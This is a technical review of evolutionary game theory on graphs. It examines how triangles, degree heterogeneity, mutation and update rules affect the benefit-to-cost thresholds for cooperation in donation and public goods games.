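Triangles first affect p(3), the probability that a walk returns to its start in three steps. After its first step, the walk must move to another neighbour of the start, with probability C(k − 1)/k, where C is the clustering coefficient, and then back to the start, with probability 1/k. So p(3) = C(k − 1)/k². By the recurrence, p(3) affects t₄ but not t₃. The threshold depends on no term beyond t₃, so triangles do not change it. Cycles of length four first affect p(4) and therefore t₅.

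Allen and colleagues state that, for every node of a regular graph, two walks starting there take N steps on average to meet again. Their proof shows this only for the average over all nodes. That is enough for the threshold, because p(0), p(1) and p(2) are the same at every node. From p(3) on, the values can differ between nodes, because some nodes may be in more triangles than others. The recurrence in this simple form then requires a graph that looks the same from every node.

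### More clustering, the same threshold

Triangles do affect how strongly like players cluster. The random graph of triangles that Vukov and colleagues built provides a simple example. Imagine an infinite version in which each player belongs to two triangles, so k = 4, and in which there are no other cycles. Let h be the probability that the lines of ancestry of two neighbours ever meet. When one line takes a step, it meets the other with probability 1/4. With probability 1/4 it moves to the third corner of their triangle, so the two lines are still neighbours. With probability 1/2 it moves into its other triangle, and must then come back before it can meet the other line. Hence

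h = 1/4 + h/4 + h²/2.

The solution below 1 is h = 1/2, compared with 1/3 on a Bethe lattice of the same degree. If half the population cooperates, a cooperator's neighbour therefore cooperates with probability 75% on the graph of triangles and 67% on the Bethe lattice. The pair approximation gives 67% for both.

Let r_n be the probability that the two ends of an n-step walk share an ancestor. Selection favours cooperation if b(r₁ − r₃) > c(1 − r₂).

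| | Bethe lattice, k = 4 | Graph of triangles, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| r₂ | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| r₃ | 1/6 | 3/8 |
| Advantage in benefits, r₁ − r₃ | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| Disadvantage in costs, 1 − r₂ | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Threshold for b/c | 4 | 4 |

On the graph of triangles, a cooperator has more cooperating neighbours, but so do its competitors, and the competitors are also more likely to cooperate. The differences between the cooperator and its competitors, in cooperating neighbours and in the probability of cooperating, both shrink by a quarter, so their ratio stays the same. The ratio is k on any infinite regular graph that looks the same from every node, however strongly players cluster, as long as some lines never meet. This follows from tracing the lines back by one step, which gives r₂ = r₁ and r₁ − r₃ = (1 − r₁)/k.

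The pair approximation thus describes the neighbourhoods on this graph incorrectly but still gives the right threshold. Triangles slow selection because cooperators gain or lose a quarter less per contest. But they also make links between cooperators and defectors a quarter less common, which weakens chance fluctuations by the same proportion, so the fixation probability does not change.

### Population size explains the gap

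For large N the threshold approaches k, but it is higher in a finite population:

| Degree k | N = 100 | N = 500 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 4.26 | 4.05 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 6.68 | 6.12 | 6.01 |
| 10 | 12.25 | 10.38 | 10.02 |

The correction comes from the −1 in each step of the recurrence. It matters most for high degrees, because the denominator is N/k − 2 and N/k shrinks as k grows. With N = 100 and k = 10, N/k is 10, so subtracting 2 reduces the denominator by a fifth.

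This matches the simulations by Ohtsuki and colleagues, in which the threshold exceeded k by more in smaller populations. The formula gives the same threshold for a ring, a lattice and a random regular graph of equal size and degree, so loops cannot cause this gap on regular graphs. In the random and scale-free graphs from the same simulations, unequal degrees also shift the threshold.

The formula is exact only as selection strength w approaches zero, while the simulations used w = 0.01. The corresponding formula for the fixation probability gives an idea of the error. To first order in w, and with payoffs added up over neighbours,

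ρ = 1/N + [wk/(2N)] [b(N/k − 2) − c(N − 2)].

For the ring of six with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.1, this gives 15.0%, compared with the exact value of 14.8%. For the ring of twenty, it gives 8.0%, compared with an exact 7.6%. Allen and colleagues also tested their general threshold on four irregular graphs of 100 nodes, with half a million runs for each estimate. The threshold was still very accurate when cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5%.

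If N is 2k or less, as in a group of 20 where everyone has 10 neighbours, selection opposes cooperation however large b is. The people a cooperator helps then make up so much of the population that they are also the cooperator's main rivals. If N is below 2k, selection can favour spite, where individuals lower their own payoff to harm their neighbours.

### Earlier proofs and a recent objection

*Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) credits the formula for finite populations to Taylor, Day and Wild, who derived it in 2007, before the general theory, for a class of highly symmetric graphs. *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (Chen, 2013) proves it for every regular graph and any number of cooperators in random positions. Chen shows that if b/c is above k, selection favours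 cooperation on all sufficiently large regular graphs of degree k, including those with many triangles. Under imitation updating, the same holds when b/c is above k + 2.

Cox, Durrett and Perkins proved that b/c > k also holds on infinite lattices with three or more dimensions, which have a cycle of length four around every square. Fixation has no meaning in an infinite population, so they instead required that if infinitely many individuals cooperate at first, any finite set of sites eventually contains only cooperators and stays that way. Allen and Nowak (2014), in *Games on graphs*, note that the same work includes a rigorous counterpart of the replicator equation on these lattices.

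For the donation game on regular graphs, triangles invalidate the derivation by pair approximation, but the threshold it gives for large populations is still correct. This makes a claim in the recent review by Wang and colleagues too broad. They write that the pair approximation does not apply to networks with triangles, because it ignores second-order neighbours. Their example is a public goods game, where the exact threshold contains the clustering coefficient but the pair approximation's does not.

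### A test based on the length of walks

The calculation suggests a general way to check whether short cycles can matter, using the number of steps n in the longest walk that enters the comparison for a given game and update rule. The condition contains return probabilities up to p(n − 1). A cycle of length L first affects p(L), so it can matter only if n ≥ L + 1.

Allen and Nowak work out which payoffs each update rule compares. The donation game adds one more step, because an individual's benefits come from its neighbours.

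| Update rule | A cooperator's payoff must exceed | Longest walk | Last return probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth-death, pairwise comparison | that of its neighbours | 2 steps | p(1) |
| Death-birth | that of individuals two steps away | 3 steps | p(2) |
| Imitation | a weighted average of both, in the ratio 2 to k | 3 steps | p(2) |

None of these conditions reaches p(3), so triangles cannot affect any of them on a regular graph. For birth-death updating the condition is b(t₂ − t₁) > c t₁. Since t₂ is always one less than t₁, this becomes −b > c(N − 1), which is impossible when b and c are positive. For imitation, the weighted average gives a threshold of

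[N(k + 2) − 2k − 2]/(N − 2k − 2),

or 6.56 for N = 100 and k = 4, compared with 6 in a large population. Games in which payoffs depend on individuals further away compare longer walks. In group games under death-birth updating the longest walk has four steps, so triangles can matter.

In this test, the k in b/c > k comes from the return probability p(2), which is the chance that, if an individual picks a random neighbour, that neighbour picks it in return. With links of equal strength, p(2) is 1/k. If each individual has four neighbours but one link is three times as strong as each of the others, individuals play with that partner and replace it three times as often. Then p(2) is (3² + 1 + 1 + 1)/6² = 1/3, and in a large population the threshold falls from 4 to 3. Allen and colleagues conclude that strong ties between pairs help cooperation most.

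### When the starting positions are not random

The proofs average over random starting positions. For a particular arrangement of several cooperators, triangles can have a small effect. Chen and colleagues calculate the threshold for any arrangement on a regular graph. If the only two cooperators are neighbours and have m other neighbours in common, it is

(b/c)* = k(N − 3 + 1/k)/(N − 2k + m/k).

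The published formula has −1/k in the numerator, but the quantities that Chen and colleagues insert give +1/k. With N = 100 and k = 4, the threshold is 4.23 if the two share no neighbours and 4.21 if they share two, both slightly below the 4.26 for random positions. Shared neighbours lower the threshold because they reduce the number of two-step routes from cooperators to defectors at the start.

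In very small populations, the starting arrangement of cooperators can determine whether selection favors cooperation. On one graph with nine nodes and k = 4, selection favors a single cooperator only if b/c exceeds 28, and it opposes a particular arrangement of several cooperators at any ratio. These differences disappear as populations grow. Chen and colleagues prove a bound that puts the threshold within 0.4 of 4 for every arrangement on every regular graph with k = 4 and N = 10,000. Under birth-death updating, selection opposes cooperation from any starting arrangement.

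### Mutation brings in longer walks

So far, offspring have always inherited their parent's strategy. Now suppose that with probability u a newborn instead becomes a cooperator or a defector with equal chance. Neither strategy can then take over permanently, so Allen and colleagues ask whether cooperators make up more than half the population on average.

Let q_n be the probability that the ends of an n-step walk share an ancestor with no mutation on either line since then. Under weak selection, the average share of cooperators is above one half if

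b(q₁ − q₃) > c(1 − q₂).

This looks like the earlier condition, but each step back in time now carries a risk u of passing a mutation. As a result q₁ equals (1 − u)q₂ instead of q₂, and the strength of clustering no longer cancels. Allen and Nowak show that on graphs that look the same from every node, clustering depends on the sum

p(0) + (1 − u)p(1) + (1 − u)²p(2) + (1 − u)³p(3) + …

All return probabilities appear in this sum, so cycles of every length can affect the threshold. Applying these equations to the two infinite graphs with k = 4 gives the following thresholds for b/c:

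| Mutation probability u | Bethe lattice | Graph of triangles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1% | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| 5% | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 4.8 | 6.0 |

Triangles make cooperation harder when mutation is common, although they still increase clustering. When mutation is rare, the difference is negligible. Allen and Nowak report that the threshold also rises with the mutation rate u in each of the graph families that earlier work examined, because mutation breaks up groups of cooperators. In models of social learning, u can represent how often people try a strategy at random.

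### Other two-player games need three lines of ancestry

In the donation game, a neighbour's contribution to a player's payoff does not depend on the player's own strategy. In a general game between strategies A and B, with payoffs a, b, c and d as before, this is true only if a + d = b + c. Otherwise the payoff depends on the combination of the two players' strategies.

McAvoy and Allen (2019) show in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* that if payoffs contain products of up to D players' strategies, the fixation probability depends on groups of up to D + 1 players. The donation game has D = 1, so pairs are enough. General two-player games have D = 2, so they require the joint ancestry of three players.

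One comparison avoids this difficulty. To find out whether a single A-player is more likely to take over a population of B-players than the reverse, pairs are sufficient in every two-player game. Under death-birth updating on a regular graph, Allen and colleagues' result reduces to

σa + b > c + σd, with σ = (k + 1 − 4k/N)/(k − 1).

Triangles do not affect this condition either. However, the condition does not determine whether A's fixation probability is above 1/N. In the earlier coordination game, with a = 2.8, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 2, a large population with k = 4 has σ = 5/3, and A meets the condition because 4.67 is greater than 4.33. Yet the pair approximation gives a single A-player a fixation probability below 1/N and a single B-player an even lower one, so both strategies have difficulty invading.

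Cycles in a graph can affect whether a strategy's fixation probability exceeds 1/N. Exact calculations for two graphs with six nodes and k = 3 show this. In the first, the individuals form two groups of three, and each is linked only to the three members of the other group, so there are no triangles. The second consists of two triangles with links between corresponding corners. Suppose A-players earn a from each other, B-players earn d from each other, and all other payoffs are 0. On both graphs, A has a higher fixation probability than B whenever a > d. But a single A-player's fixation probability exceeds 1/6 only if a/d is above 1.77 on the graph without triangles and 1.68 on the graph with them. Triangles may not account for the whole difference, because the graph with triangles also has fewer cycles of length four (three instead of nine).

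## Graphs whose members have different numbers of neighbours

In most real populations some individuals have many more neighbours than others, so it is unclear which value of k to use in the rule b/c > k. Ohtsuki and colleagues used the average degree. Szabó and Fáth also state the rule this way and judge that it agrees well enough with simulations. The rule can be tested more strictly against the exact threshold for death-birth updating, t₂/(t₃ − t₁), which holds on any graph if the walks start at nodes chosen in proportion to their degree.

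The exact threshold uses averaged payoffs, while Ohtsuki and colleagues added them up. This difference matters on irregular graphs because adding payoffs gives well-connected individuals larger gains and losses. The starting position also matters. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*, show that without selection a strategy's chance of taking over is proportional to the degree of the node where it starts, so it equals the benchmark 1/N only on average.

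### Stars and joined stars

A star is a graph in which one node, the hub, is linked to n leaves that have no other neighbours. It has no cycles, and its average degree is just below 2. If only these two properties mattered, selection would favour cooperation once b/c exceeded about 2, as on a long ring.

Allen and colleagues show that selection never favours cooperation on a star, however large b is. A random walk alternates between the hub and the leaves, so walks of one and three steps both connect the hub with a random leaf. Hence t₃ = t₁, and the benefits cancel. The same conclusion follows from who competes. When a leaf dies, the hub always fills the site, as with the end nodes of a Cayley tree, so payoffs matter only when the hub dies and the leaves compete. All leaves have received the same amount from the dead hub, so a cooperating leaf's payoff is lower than a defecting leaf's by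 c. Defectors therefore have the advantage in every contest, under both weak and strong selection.

Now link the hubs of two large stars. The graph is still a tree with an average degree near 2, but the threshold is 5/2 (2.52 if each star has 100 leaves). When one hub dies, the other hub now competes with the leaves. Suppose that one star consists of cooperators and the other of defectors. If the defecting hub dies, the cooperating hub has earned almost b − c and the defecting leaves nothing. If the cooperating hub dies, its leaves have earned b − c and the defecting hub almost nothing. Cooperators are thus ahead by b − c in contests between the stars, and behind by c in contests within a mixed star. For large stars t₂ = 5 and t₃ − t₁ = 2, so the condition is 2b > 5c, or

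2(b − c) > 3c.

The left side comes from contests between the stars and the right side from contests within them.

The following trees all have an average degree near 2. The values are limits for large graphs.

| Tree | Threshold for b/c |
|---|---|
| Long line of individuals | 2 |
| Two stars, linked hub to hub | 5/2 |
| Two stars, linked leaf to leaf | 14/5 |
| Two stars, linked leaf to hub | 3 |
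| Single star | none |

The absence of cycles is therefore not enough to justify the rule, because the pair approximation also assumes that all players have similar surroundings, which is not true in a star.

The threshold can fall below the average degree. When the hubs of m large stars are all linked to each other, the threshold is (3m − 1)/(2m − 2), which is 2 for three stars and approaches 3/2 for many, while the average degree stays near 2. *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation* (2018) contains the same formula and introduces the term "super-promoters of cooperation" for graphs whose threshold is below their average degree. Such graphs are very rare.

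Short cycles can also help cooperation. Allen and colleagues' threshold does not exist for a large star, but it is 8 if we link the leaves in pairs, so that the graph consists of triangles that meet at the hub.

These values depend on averaging payoffs. Allen and colleagues also derive a formula for summed payoffs, which gives a threshold approaching 1 for two large stars linked at their hubs. With summed payoffs, the hub of a cooperating star earns about n(b − c), which outweighs the cost c that decides contests between leaves. A single star still never favours cooperation.

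### A survey of 1.3 million graphs

Stars are extreme cases, so Allen and colleagues also calculated the exact threshold for 1.3 million random graphs with 100 to 150 nodes, drawn from ten models of how networks form. On 71% of them, selection favours cooperation if b/c is high enough. On the others, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation, and where t₃ is smaller than t₁, selection can favour spite instead. The threshold tended to rise with the average degree until cooperation became impossible, but it varied considerably among graphs with the same average degree.

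Every positive threshold in the survey was higher than the graph's average degree. Part of this gap comes from population size, since a regular graph with 100 nodes and k = 4 has a threshold of 4.26. The survey supports the average degree as a lower bound on the threshold for ordinary random graphs, but the clusters of stars show that this bound does not hold for all graphs.

Even a complete list of degrees does not determine the threshold. Allen and colleagues found this by examining all graphs with up to seven nodes. One of their examples is the list 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, which fits two six-node trees, each with three branches attached to a central node. Solving the equations gives a threshold of 3.02 for the tree whose branches contain one, two and two nodes, and 3.11 for the tree whose branches contain one, one and three.

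Allen and colleagues also calculated thresholds for three large human networks:

| Network | Nodes | Average degree | Threshold for b/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family, friends and co-workers in the Framingham Heart Study | 5,253 | 6.5 | 7.96 |
| Facebook contacts | 4,039 | 43.7 | 48.5 |
| Co-authors in general relativity | 4,159 | 6.5 | 6.6 |

The average degree is too low by about 2% of its value for the co-author network, 11% for Facebook and 22% for Framingham. Agreement is best on the co-author network, where every paper with three authors creates a triangle.

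### The average degree of a neighbour

Well-connected individuals have more neighbours who can die, so they compete for vacant sites more often than others. Suppose half the individuals have two neighbours each and half have six. The average number of neighbours is 4, but three quarters of all link ends belong to individuals with six neighbours, so an individual at the end of a random link has 5 neighbours on average. In general this average is ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, where k is an individual's number of neighbours and the angle brackets mean averages over all individuals.

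Konno (2010), in *A Condition for Cooperation in a Game on Complex Networks*, repeats the pair approximation for death-birth updating with this quantity. The derivation assumes that the degrees of neighbours are uncorrelated, and gives every competitor, and every neighbour of a competitor, the degree ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩. The result is

b/c > ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩.

A competing cooperator still has one more cooperating neighbour than a competing defector, but it now loses c for each of its neighbours, who number ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ on average. In scale-free networks, ⟨k²⟩ can grow without limit as the network grows. Konno therefore concludes that very large networks of this kind never favour cooperation.

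Allen and colleagues compared the average degree of a neighbour with their exact thresholds and found it a reasonable approximation for many graphs. But thresholds still varied widely among graphs with the same average. Joined stars are the worst case, because the degrees of neighbours are strongly correlated. For two stars with 100 leaves each, Konno's formula gives about 51, while the exact threshold is 2.52.

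The comparison is not entirely fair to Konno, who adds up payoffs while Allen and colleagues average them. With averaging, one extra cooperating neighbour adds only b/k to the payoff of a competitor of degree k, and cooperating costs c. The average of 1/k over all link ends is 1/⟨k⟩, so Konno's argument would then lead back to the average degree.

Li and colleagues also add up payoffs, but their threshold is the average degree. They use a diffusion approximation that tracks the share of link ends belonging to cooperators instead of the share of cooperators. If a cooperator pays a fixed total cost c and divides the benefit b among its neighbours, their threshold is the harmonic mean of the degrees, which is lower still. Like Konno, Li and colleagues report simulations in support of their formulas. Neither Konno's formula nor the average degree can hold for every graph, since both predict a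 finite threshold for a star, which has no finite threshold.

Morita had already used ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ for a different question, the equilibrium shares of two coexisting strategies under birth-death updating. An offspring replaces a random neighbour of its parent, so the site it takes is also reached by following a link. Morita therefore replaces k with ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ in the equation for clustering, but keeps the average degree in the equation that balances payoffs. In the coexistence game, with an average degree of 4, 10,000 nodes and no movement, the two equations give the following shares.

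| Graph | ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ | Predicted share of A |
|---|---|---|
| Random regular | 4 | 0.64 |
| Erdős–Rényi | 5 | 0.52 |
| Barabási–Albert | about 9.2 | 0.38 |

An Erdős–Rényi graph links random pairs of nodes, so most degrees are close to the average. A Barabási–Albert graph grows node by node, and new nodes are more likely to link to well-connected ones, which makes the graph scale-free. Unequal degrees weaken clustering in Morita's equations, just as movement does. As a Barabási–Albert graph grows, the predicted share approaches 0.29, the value for very fast movement.

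Morita's simulations agreed well with the theory on Erdős–Rényi graphs and less well on Barabási–Albert graphs. The equations assume that q(A|A) and q(B|B) are the same for players of every degree. In simulations on Barabási–Albert graphs, the share of A hardly depended on degree, but both probabilities fell as degree rose. A hub's neighbours were less likely to share its strategy than the neighbours of a low-degree player, and two variables for the whole population cannot represent this difference. Morita did not track each degree separately because the results would have been too complicated to interpret.

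### Effective degree

In the exact theory, the threshold depends on a weighted average of individuals' two-step return probabilities. Let pᵢ be this probability for individual i, which on a regular graph is 1/k for everyone. Allen and colleagues show that the threshold is 1/p̄, where p̄ is the weighted average of the pᵢ, when the graph is large and each node's share of all link ends is tiny compared with pᵢ. An individual's weight is its degree multiplied by its remeeting time τᵢ, the expected time until two random walks that start at i meet again.

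The result is simplest on isothermal graphs, where every individual has the same total link weight, which we can set to 1. Individuals may spread this weight over many contacts or concentrate it on a few. In their later paper on such graphs, Allen and colleagues measure the effective number of contacts of individual i by its Simpson degree,

κᵢ = 1/(sum of the squared weights of i's links),

which equals 1/pᵢ. In the earlier example of four links, one of them three times as strong as each of the others, κᵢ = 3.

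The effective degree of the whole graph is

κ̃ = N²/(sum of τᵢ/κᵢ over all individuals).

Since the remeeting times add up to N², this is a harmonic mean of the Simpson degrees, weighted by remeeting time. Under death-birth updating, the threshold is the formula for regular graphs with κ̃ in place of k:

(b/c)* = (N − 2)/(N/κ̃ − 2).

Under birth-death updating, selection never favours cooperation on an isothermal graph, as on regular graphs.

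Small values dominate a harmonic mean, so a few hubs with many contacts need not prevent cooperation. Suppose half the population is arranged in a ring and the other half in a complete graph, and extremely weak links connect the two halves. The Simpson degrees are 2 in the ring and N/2 − 1 in the complete graph. Because the halves are equal in size, the effective degree is exactly the ordinary harmonic mean,

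κ̃ = 4(N − 2)/(N + 2),

which approaches 4 as N grows. With N = 100 the effective degree is 3.84 and the threshold is 4.08, although the arithmetic mean of the Simpson degrees is 25.5. In the complete graph on its own, selection would never favour cooperation.

Calculating κ̃ requires the remeeting times, which in turn require the coalescence times for all pairs. The unweighted harmonic mean of the Simpson degrees avoids this calculation by treating all remeeting times as equal. Allen and colleagues tested it on two families of random isothermal graphs. In one family, 200 individuals had random positions in a square and interacted mostly with others nearby. In the other, 400 individuals formed a network with hubs. The harmonic mean was the best simple estimate of κ̃ in almost all cases, and the average number of neighbours was usually far too high an estimate.

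The estimate is reliable if the position of a random walk soon stops depending on where it started. The spectral gap g, a number between 0 and 1, measures how quickly this happens. It is 1 minus the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link weights. Allen and colleagues prove that on large graphs no remeeting time exceeds about N/g. The average remeeting time is N, so if g is close to 1 no individual can have much more weight than the average. The limit on remeeting times also implies that, in the limit of large graphs, κ̃ lies between the harmonic mean of the smallest fraction g of the Simpson degrees and that of the largest fraction g. If half the individuals have κᵢ = 2, half have κᵢ = 10 and g = 0.8, these bounds are 2.9 and 4.0, and the harmonic mean of the whole population is 3.3. If g = 0.5, the bounds are 2 and 10, which are just the smallest and largest Simpson degrees.

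The ring joined to the complete graph has a spectral gap close to zero, because a walk hardly ever crosses between the halves. The harmonic mean can therefore be right without a large gap, but it can also be badly wrong. If the ring contains 10% of a large population, the harmonic mean is 20, while Allen and colleagues' formula for two groups gives an effective degree of about 71. Two walks that start in the ring meet again in 28% of the average time, so the ring's members have less weight in the effective degree than their share of the population.

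### Approximate thresholds for any network

Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, derive a threshold that does not require coalescence times and applies to any weighted network. They use a quenched mean-field approximation, which gives each individual its own probability of cooperating but ignores correlations between individuals. For the donation game with averaged payoffs, their condition leads to

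(b/c)* ≈ (N − 2η)/(N p̄ − 2η).

Here p̄ is the average of the pᵢ weighted by total link weight alone, and η is the mean square of the individuals' total link weights divided by the square of their mean. If all totals are equal, η = 1. (The published formula has an extra N in the denominator, which does not follow from the preceding step.)

This is the exact formula with every remeeting time set to the same value, N/η. On isothermal graphs it therefore amounts to using the harmonic mean of the Simpson degrees. On a network where all links have equal weight, p̄ = 1/⟨k⟩ whatever the arrangement of the links, and the threshold becomes

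(b/c)* ≈ (N − 2η)/(N/⟨k⟩ − 2η).

For large networks, the threshold is therefore again the average degree, provided that η stays small compared with N/⟨k⟩. In smaller networks, unequal degrees raise the threshold. With N = 100 and an average degree of 4, the threshold is 4.26 on a regular graph, where the formula is exact, and about 4.6 on a scale-free network with η = 2.07. The formula also predicts that cooperation becomes impossible once the average degree exceeds N/(2η), which fits the pattern in the survey of 1.3 million graphs.

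On a star, N/⟨k⟩ equals 2η, so the formula correctly gives no finite threshold. For two large stars linked at their hubs, it gives a threshold of 3 instead of 5/2. On networks with equal link weights, its positive values are always higher than the average degree, so it can't reproduce the clusters of stars whose thresholds are lower than that.

Wang and colleagues compared their formula with exact thresholds on networks of 10 to 100 nodes with an average degree of 4 and uniformly distributed link weights. The formula was more than 95% accurate overall, with more scatter at 10 nodes. They also simulated networks of 100 nodes at the predicted thresholds to test whether a cooperator's fixation probability was 1/N. The predictions were accurate for uniform and normal distributions of link weights, and at least 95% accurate for exponential ones. With power-law weights, where a few links are very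 strong, the predictions were off by about 10% on random regular and small-world networks.

The formula also suggests a way to lower the threshold without changing who is linked to whom. Since p̄ rises when individuals with few neighbours concentrate their interactions on each other, Wang and colleagues set each link's weight to 1/(kᵢkⱼ), where kᵢ and kⱼ are the degrees at its two ends. According to the formula, this weighting raised the share of networks that can support cooperation from 79% to 87% among about 30,000 random networks of 100 nodes. For a karate club with 34 members and 77 friendships, a standard test case in network research, the approximate threshold fell from 7.35 to 3.68.

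The threshold for cooperation also depends on how often individuals update their strategies. *Doubly heterogeneous networks facilitate the emergence of collective cooperation* (2023) reports thresholds close to the average degree when everyone updates equally often. On networks with unequal degrees, the threshold is higher if well-connected individuals update more often than others and lower if they update less often. Differences in update frequency hardly change the threshold on networks where everyone has the same degree.

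## Group games, where triangles change the threshold

In the donation game, an individual's payoff depends only on its immediate neighbours. In the usual public goods game on a graph, it also depends on its neighbours' neighbours. Each individual hosts a game for itself and its k neighbours, so everyone plays in k + 1 games with k + 1 members each. A cooperator contributes c to each of its games. Each game multiplies its total contributions by r and divides the result equally among all members, whether they contributed or not. An individual's payoff is its average over the k + 1 games.

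A contributor gets back r/(k + 1) of what it puts in. If r exceeds k + 1, it gets back more than it put in, so a social dilemma exists only for r between 1 and k + 1.

### Where the clustering coefficient comes from

Suppose we choose the host of one of an individual's games at random, and then a random member of that game. The individual's average benefit is rc times the probability that this member cooperates. There are (k + 1)² equally likely combinations of host and member. Going from the individual to the host and then to the member takes no steps on the graph in the one combination where the individual is both, one step in 2k combinations, and two steps in the remaining k².

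Under death-birth updating, a cooperator must earn more than individuals two steps away. Their benefits come from up to two steps further, so the comparison now includes walks of four steps. With the average coalescence times t_n from the donation game, selection favours cooperation if

r [t₂ + 2k(t₃ − t₁) + k²(t₄ − t₂)] / (k + 1)² > t₂.

The recurrence for these times gives t₂ = N − 2, t₃ − t₁ = N/k − 2 and t₄ − t₂ = N/k + N p(3) − 2. The last expression contains p(3), the probability that a random walk returns to its start in three steps, which is C(k − 1)/k². The threshold is therefore

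r* = (N − 2)(k + 1)² / [N(k + 3 + C(k − 1)) − 2(k + 1)²],

and in a large population

r* = (k + 1)² / [k + 3 + C(k − 1)].

Wang and Szolnoki reach p(3) by the same comparison of walks, and Wang and Su obtain this formula as a special case of a theory for arbitrary graphs. The formula assumes that the graph looks the same from every node. Since C is in the denominator, triangles lower the threshold. Cycles of length four would first affect p(4), which is not in the formula.

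The pair approximation gives a threshold of (k + 1)²/(k + 3), the exact result for C = 0. Li, Wu and Wang (2013) derived this threshold in *Cooperation with both synergistic and local interactions can be worse than each alone* and found that it agreed well with simulations on random regular graphs of 400 nodes, using a million runs per estimate. But these graphs have so few triangles that, even with k = 10, C is only about 0.02. This lowers the threshold by little more than 1%, so the simulations could not reveal the missing dependence on C.

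On lattices and rings the difference is much larger:

| Graph | k | C | Exact r* | Pair approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 4 | 0 | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| Kagome lattice | 4 | 1/3 | 3.13 | 3.57 |
| Ring | 4 | 1/2 | 2.94 | 3.57 |
| Triangular lattice | 6 | 2/5 | 4.45 | 5.44 |
| Square lattice with diagonals | 8 | 3/7 | 5.79 | 7.36 |
| Square lattice, five-by-five neighbourhood | 24 | 12/23 | 16.0 | 23.1 |

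The pair approximation gives the exact threshold on the square lattice, despite the lattice's many four-cycles, but overestimates it by 44% for the five-by-five neighbourhood. The error is bounded because, as C approaches 1, the exact threshold approaches (k + 1)/2, which is at least half the pair approximation's value.

### Why triangles help contributors

A benefit promotes the giver's strategy only if the recipient is more likely to share that strategy than the recipient's competitors are. Let f be the probability that a player shares an ancestor with the giver. One step back in time, a player's line of ancestry is at a random neighbour. For everyone except the giver, f is therefore the average of f over that player's neighbours. (This holds in large populations on graphs that look the same from every node, where it does not matter which of the two lines we trace back first.)

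Under death-birth updating, the recipient's competitors are two steps away from it. If the recipient is at least two links from the giver, applying the averaging rule twice shows that its f equals the average f of its competitors, so the benefit has no effect on the giver's strategy. If the recipient is a neighbour of the giver, the rule fails at the giver, which is one of the recipient's k neighbours, so a benefit to a neighbour is worth 1/k as much as the same benefit to the giver. In the donation game, this gives the familiar rule b/k > c.

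In the public goods game, two linked players share the two groups they host and one more for each common neighbour, or 2 + C(k − 1) groups on average. A contributor receives k + 1 shares itself. Its k neighbours together add 2 + C(k − 1) shares, because benefits to each neighbour are weighted by 1/k. The sum, k + 3 + C(k − 1), is the denominator of r*.

When every player has k = 4 neighbours, a contributor's five groups have 20 places for other players. On the infinite Bethe lattice, neighbours fill 8 of these places and players two links away fill 12. On the infinite graph in which every player belongs to two triangles, neighbours fill 12 and players two links away fill 8. The triangles lower the threshold from 25/7 to 25/8 because more of the benefits go to neighbours. On a square lattice, four-cycles make some players two links apart share two groups, but benefits to players two links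 away do not affect the threshold.

Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025) report in *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates* that overlap between groups also helps cooperation in a model where groups are part of the network itself.

### Other update rules

Under pairwise comparison, a recipient's competitors are its own neighbours. A single application of the averaging rule then shows that benefits to anyone but the giver have no effect. Only the returned part of the contribution counts, so selection favours cooperation if r > k + 1, or in a finite population if

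r > (N − 1)(k + 1)/(N − k − 1).

Triangles change how a contribution is split between neighbours and players further away, but not how much returns to the contributor, so the threshold cannot depend on C. Birth-death updating has the same threshold on regular graphs. In large populations, these rules therefore favour cooperation only when players get back more from their own contribution than they put in.

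Wang and Szolnoki connect the update rules through an inertia parameter, τ. In their version of imitation, a player who is updating multiplies its own fitness by e^τ, so a larger τ makes it more reluctant to change. A cooperator then has to out-earn a mixture of neighbours and players two steps away, weighted 2e^τ to k, and a benefit to a neighbour is worth 1/(k + 2e^τ) instead of 1/k. On the square lattice, the threshold is 3.57 under death-birth updating (τ → −∞), 3.95 under ordinary imitation (τ = 0), 4.28 for τ = 1 and 5 when inertia is very strong. Inertia therefore hinders cooperation and weakens the effect of triangles, because cooperation and the triangle effect both depend on the value of benefits to neighbours.

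In small, dense populations the order can change. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) find in *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* that, on networks with little clustering, group cooperation can do better when individuals rely more on their own payoff and less on their neighbours'. In the finite-population formulas without triangles, death-birth updating has a higher threshold than pairwise comparison if k(k + 1) exceeds 2(N − 1). With N = 100 and k = 14, the threshold is 17.6 for death-birth updating and 17.5 for pairwise comparison. A clustering coefficient of 0.1 lowers the death-birth threshold to 16.0 and leaves the other unchanged.

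### Stars, fans and small worlds

On irregular graphs, group games can favour cooperation where the donation game cannot. On a star, Wang and Su find a threshold of r = 4 under death-birth updating, whatever the number of leaves. As in the donation game, payoffs matter only when the hub dies and the leaves compete. Every leaf gets the same share from the hub's group and the same benefit from the hub's contribution to the leaf's own group. A cooperating leaf contributes c to each of these two groups and gets rc/2 back from its own, which has only two members, so it does better than a defecting leaf if r > 4.

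Linking the leaves in pairs turns the star into a fan of triangles that meet at the hub. The threshold for a large star is 4 under both death-birth updating and pairwise comparison. For a large fan, it falls to 27/8 under death-birth updating but rises to 21/4 under pairwise comparison. Wang and Su attribute the difference between the rules to clustering. The extra links also enlarge the leaves' groups from two members to three, which by itself reduces how much of its contribution a leaf gets back.

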